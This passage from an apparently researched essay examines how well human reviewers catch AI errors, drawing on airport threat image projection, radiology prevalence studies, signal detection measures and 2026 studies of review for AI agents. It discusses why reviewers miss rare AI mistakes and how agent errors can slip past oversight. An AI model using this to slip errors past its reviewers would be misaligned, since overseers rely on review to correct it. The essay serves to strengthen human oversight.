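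Existing law often unintentionally discourages meaningful human control. Developers have a reason to keep a doctor in charge of a diagnosis, because the doctor is then more likely to be liable for a mistake. But if medical AI becomes good enough, doctors may face lawsuits for departing from its advice, so they would remain in the loop with less and less reason to disagree.

### Remove the human, or stop using the system

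The same evidence of poor review has led people to opposite conclusions. Crootof and colleagues cite the law professor Orly Lobel, who has proposed banning people from the loop in some circumstances, where they would reduce the benefits of automation and risk adding error and bias. Green argues that if officials don't trust an algorithm to work without frequent human overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

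Both can be right, because a low catch rate shows only that the AI with a reviewer is about as good as the AI alone. In this invented example, two agencies each make 1,000 decisions, and their reviewers never override a correct one:

| Wrong decisions | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 100 | 100 |
| AI alone | 60 | 150 |
| AI with a reviewer | 58 | 145 |

The reviewers at both agencies catch about 3% of the AI's errors. If catching errors is their only job, Agency A can remove its reviewers with little loss of accuracy. Agency B should go back to letting people decide. A study that measured only the catch rate would produce the same result for both agencies.

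For weapons, the most important rows of that table are missing. No public data compare the errors of soldiers and autonomous weapons in the same battles, and an army can also decide not to attack. Poor supervision of the Patriot batteries could be a reason to automate them fully or to restrict their use, depending on how many friendly aircraft and incoming missiles they would hit under each arrangement.

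Without such data, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Green would require the agency to show that the system and its reviewers work before it uses them. Arkin's moratorium puts the same burden on those who want autonomous weapons, while the statements from Shenzhen don't assign it to anyone.

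## Testing reviewers with planted errors and counting what they add

To show that its reviewers are effective, as Green would require, an agency has to find out whether they are right when they disagree with the AI. One way is to test them with planted cases whose answers are known. Airports have done this for years by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. The results help show which screeners are better, but screeners seem to catch a smaller share of real threats than of planted ones.

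### Four measures and what they miss

None of these measures counts a disagreement as a mistake unless the reviewer was wrong:

| Measure | Calculation | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Errors caught ÷ errors in the test | Cases with a known AI error | Kinds of error that the test leaves out |
| False override rate | Correct decisions overridden ÷ correct decisions reviewed | Cases where the AI is known to be right | How much harm each wrong override does |
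| Marginal catches | Errors that only this reviewer caught | Results from every other check on the same cases | Errors that got past every check |
| Cost per error avoided | Cost of reviews and wrong overrides ÷ marginal catches | Staff time and the cost of a wrong override | How serious the avoided errors were |

The first two measures are meaningful only together, because a reviewer can get a perfect catch rate by rejecting everything or a perfect false override rate by approving everything.

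In the earlier break-even example, with an AI that gets 3% of 10,000 cases wrong, the reviewer caught 180 errors and overrode 388 correct decisions. Suppose an automatic check would have caught 120 of those errors anyway, so the reviewer added only 60 catches. If each review costs $1 and each wrong override costs $5, the total cost is $11,940, which is $66 per error caught but $199 per error that the check would have missed. The reviewer is worth having only if an error that gets through does more than $199 of damage on average.

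### How many known errors a test needs

The number of known errors needed to estimate a catch rate is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Here *p* is the expected catch rate, *m* is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 gives the usual 95% confidence. For a catch rate of 60% and a margin of 10 percentage points, *n* is about 92.

If the AI errs in 3% of cases, an organisation would need about 3,070 ordinary cases with known answers to find 92 errors. If an expert needs ten minutes to establish each answer, that is more than 500 hours of work. The organisation could plant 92 errors instead. With either method, a more precise estimate requires many more cases. A margin of error of 5 points takes about 369 planted errors or 12,300 ordinary cases.

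These numbers are for one reviewer. A team can pool its results to estimate its average catch rate, but 92 errors spread over ten people are too few to estimate any one person's rate well.

Planted errors can't measure the false override rate, because reviewers can only make a false override when the decision is correct. To estimate a rate of 4% to within one point, an organisation needs reviewers to check about 1,475 correct decisions. These are plentiful, but someone has to confirm that they are correct.

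Planting errors too quickly can also spoil the test. Adding 92 errors to 3,000 ordinary cases would raise the error rate from 3% to about 6%, which might make the reviewer more alert than usual. At one planted error per 100 cases, a reviewer who handles 200 cases a day would need about 46 working days to see all 92.

### Fake threats in airport baggage

Airports test screeners with a method called threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether it was a fake. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image. If not, staff search the bag.

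The software records each fake threat as caught or missed. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose catch rate falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked whether the scores distinguish good screeners from lucky ones. They split each screener's results into two random halves and checked how closely the halves matched. This gives a figure for reliability:

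reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

A reliability of 0.7 means 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflects real differences. About 100 fake threats per screener were enough to reach it while the test was still fairly hard. But 0.7 is good enough only for rough comparisons, such as between two groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the screener, and reaching 0.8 took 214 fake threats on average.

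The numbers of fake threats here (100) and errors in the calculation above (92) are similar by coincidence. Testing one person with 92 errors is enough to estimate their catch rate to within 10 points, whereas reliability also depends on how much people differ. Over the four years, the average catch rate rose above 90% and the screeners became harder to tell apart, so the number of fake threats needed for a reliability of 0.8 rose from 159 in the first half-year to 324 in the last. By then, 82% of the screeners had seen too few, so an airport that penalised low scorers would have punished some of them for bad luck.

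The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, but many stayed in use for a long time. Buser and colleagues suggest replacing the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

### Whether the scores predict real performance

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fake images had almost 50% higher odds of finding the item in these tests. This is good evidence that the fake images measure a relevant skill, though an earlier study by other researchers found a modest correlation in one data set and none in another.

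Screeners found 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for the fake images. One likely reason is that the fakes are easier to spot. In another study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged that roughly a third of such images looked unrealistic. An airport can use the scores to compare screeners, but it shouldn't assume that someone who catches 90% of the fakes will catch 90% of real bombs.

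The airport's data also had no usable false alarm rate. The system counted how many ordinary bags each screener rejected, but many of those bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. A screener with a high score might be observant or might just stop a lot of bags.

### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

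Experts are affected too. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. Spreading the cases out meant that only about 1% of the women whose mammograms the radiologists read had cancer. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one laboratory session.

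| | Ordinary work (about 1% cancer) | Laboratory (50% cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

Seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists missed in ordinary work were found by all six laboratory readers. The settings differed in other ways, and the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. But they presumably had more reason to be careful when they thought the patients were real.

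The planted healthy cases make it possible to ask whether the radiologists saw less or had become more reluctant to raise an alarm. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain how signal detection theory separates the two:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

*H* is the share of targets caught, *F* is the share of harmless cases flagged, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling targets from harmless cases, and a higher *c* means they need more evidence before flagging a case.

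With the figures from Evans and colleagues, the formulas give a *c* of 0.16 in ordinary work and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the radiologists were more reluctant to flag a case in ordinary work. Their d′ was also lower there (1.37 against 1.79), but there were so few cases that the difference could be due to chance. Caruso and colleagues report that earlier researchers consistently attributed the effect mainly to the criterion.

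As an AI improves, its errors become rarer, and reviewers will probably miss a larger share of those that remain. An experiment in which half of the AI's answers are wrong will therefore likely overstate how well reviewers catch errors at work.

Rare kinds of error may be especially easy to miss. Players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to see.

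### Whether planted errors make reviewers better

If reviewers miss errors because they rarely see them, planting more should help. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport screeners examined five sets of bags. Threats were common only in the fourth set. The screeners got better at detecting threats there, and the improvement carried over to the fifth set, where threats were rare again.

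Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a method closer to the one airports use. Students looked for a T among Ls, and only 10% of the ordinary displays contained one. When the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a T among 250 ordinary ones, and pointed out the T after each answer, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

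The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In a second experiment, students looked for the letters T and O. When every planted display contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that students improved because they looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, not because they examined more of the display. A company that plants only factual errors in an AI's reports might therefore get reviewers who are good at spotting wrong dates but still miss a badly reasoned conclusion.

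Planting errors can have other drawbacks or fail to help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes Wolfe's attempts to reduce the prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

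Giving reviewers feedback on every case can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which the prevalence effect was stronger with feedback or appeared only with it. People learn that targets are rare from a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers. Telling reviewers only about the planted errors avoids this, because it makes errors seem more common than they are.

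### Independent judgments and adjudication

Planted errors test reviewers only on the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. To find others, an organisation can have two people judge the same real cases without seeing each other's answers or the AI's, and ask a third person to settle their disagreements. Breast screening programmes do something similar when they arbitrate between two radiologists.

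*What Should We Remove?* (2026) used this method to check software that looks for overlap between the problems used to train AI models and those used to test them. Two reviewers judged 594 pairs of problems and agreed on 531 of them (89.4%). An independent third review settled the other 63.

Adjudication can miss mistakes that both reviewers make, because nobody rechecks the cases on which they agree. If the two reviewers had each made unrelated mistakes on 5.6% of the pairs, they would have disagreed about as often as they did, and only about two pairs would have been misjudged by both. If they tended to make mistakes on the same pairs, there could be many more shared mistakes. An organisation can estimate how many by also sending the third person a random sample of the agreed cases.

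Once the answers are settled, the organisation can compare them with the AI's answers and its ordinary reviewers' decisions. This gives a catch rate for real errors, a false override rate and a count of marginal catches. It requires at least two extra judgments per case, so it suits an occasional audit better than daily monitoring.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that one human label per output is generally not enough to work out an AI's accuracy if nobody knows how reliable the people are. Suppose an AI and a reviewer agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions. They could each be right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, or either one could always be right while the other is right 82% of the time.

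### Human review as a control that needs testing

Some recent methods for deciding when a person should check an AI assume that the person is always right. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) makes this assumption explicitly to simplify the analysis, and leaves imperfect reviewers to future work. The assumption is reasonable for studying the mathematics, but a company that relied on it to set staffing would overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch.

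*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) takes a better approach to AI agents in drug development. A company first rates an agent's risk without counting human review. It then tests the review as one of the safeguards, along with the rest of the process. This stops a company from calling a dangerous agent low-risk just because a person signs off on its work.

One of their examples is an agent that ranks hospitals as sites for a clinical trial. If one part of the system fails to pass on the hospitals' current capacity, the ranking may look sensible but be misleading. A company could test its reviewers by giving them a ranking with this fault.

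How much review a system needs also depends on whether anyone can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level. The researchers then looked for the cheapest way to divide the cases between the AI and a clinician while getting at least 76% of the final answers right.

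By itself, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 was right 72.5%. Yet to reach the target, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, which is 960 fewer reviews per 10,000 cases for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's confidence probably predicted its mistakes better than GPT-5.4's did.

However, Chatrath and colleagues assumed the clinicians' accuracy instead of measuring it, and the amount of review needed depends heavily on that accuracy. A clinician who never made mistakes could raise GPT-5.4's accuracy to 76% by checking about 12% of its cases, chosen at random. The 39.2% figure presumably allows for clinicians' mistakes and for chance in the test. A hospital would need its own clinicians' catch rate and false override rate to work out how much review it needs.

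### Objections to planted errors

Planted errors may not resemble real ones. An organisation can make them more realistic by reusing mistakes its AI has made, but only those that someone has already found, so the test leaves out the mistakes everyone missed, which matter most for this purpose.

Realistic errors are especially hard to plant in the work of AI agents. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude trace what went wrong in 95 failed tasks. The first error typically entered about a fifth of the way through and became visible much later. Changing one number in a finished report is a much simpler test than planting a false assumption early and letting it shape the rest of the work. Anthropic's Claude Code study replaced the command shown in a permission prompt, so it also tested whether people notice an obviously dangerous step, not a slow accumulation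 of small mistakes.

Testing also takes time, and the planted errors must not cause harm. Evans and colleagues invented names and record numbers for their 100 mammograms and had to keep the results out of official records. They call the process challenging but think a hospital could make it routine. A bank that plants a bad loan application must likewise make sure nobody pays out the money. The effort is easiest to justify where an organisation makes many similar decisions and a missed error does serious harm.

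Finally, some of a reviewer's work has no error rate. Nobody can plant an error in a moderation case where both answers are defensible. A benefits officer who gives applicants a hearing may catch no errors all year and still do the job well. An agency can check whether the officer had read the file, had the power to change the decision and gave reasons the applicant could contest, but only by looking at the hearings themselves.
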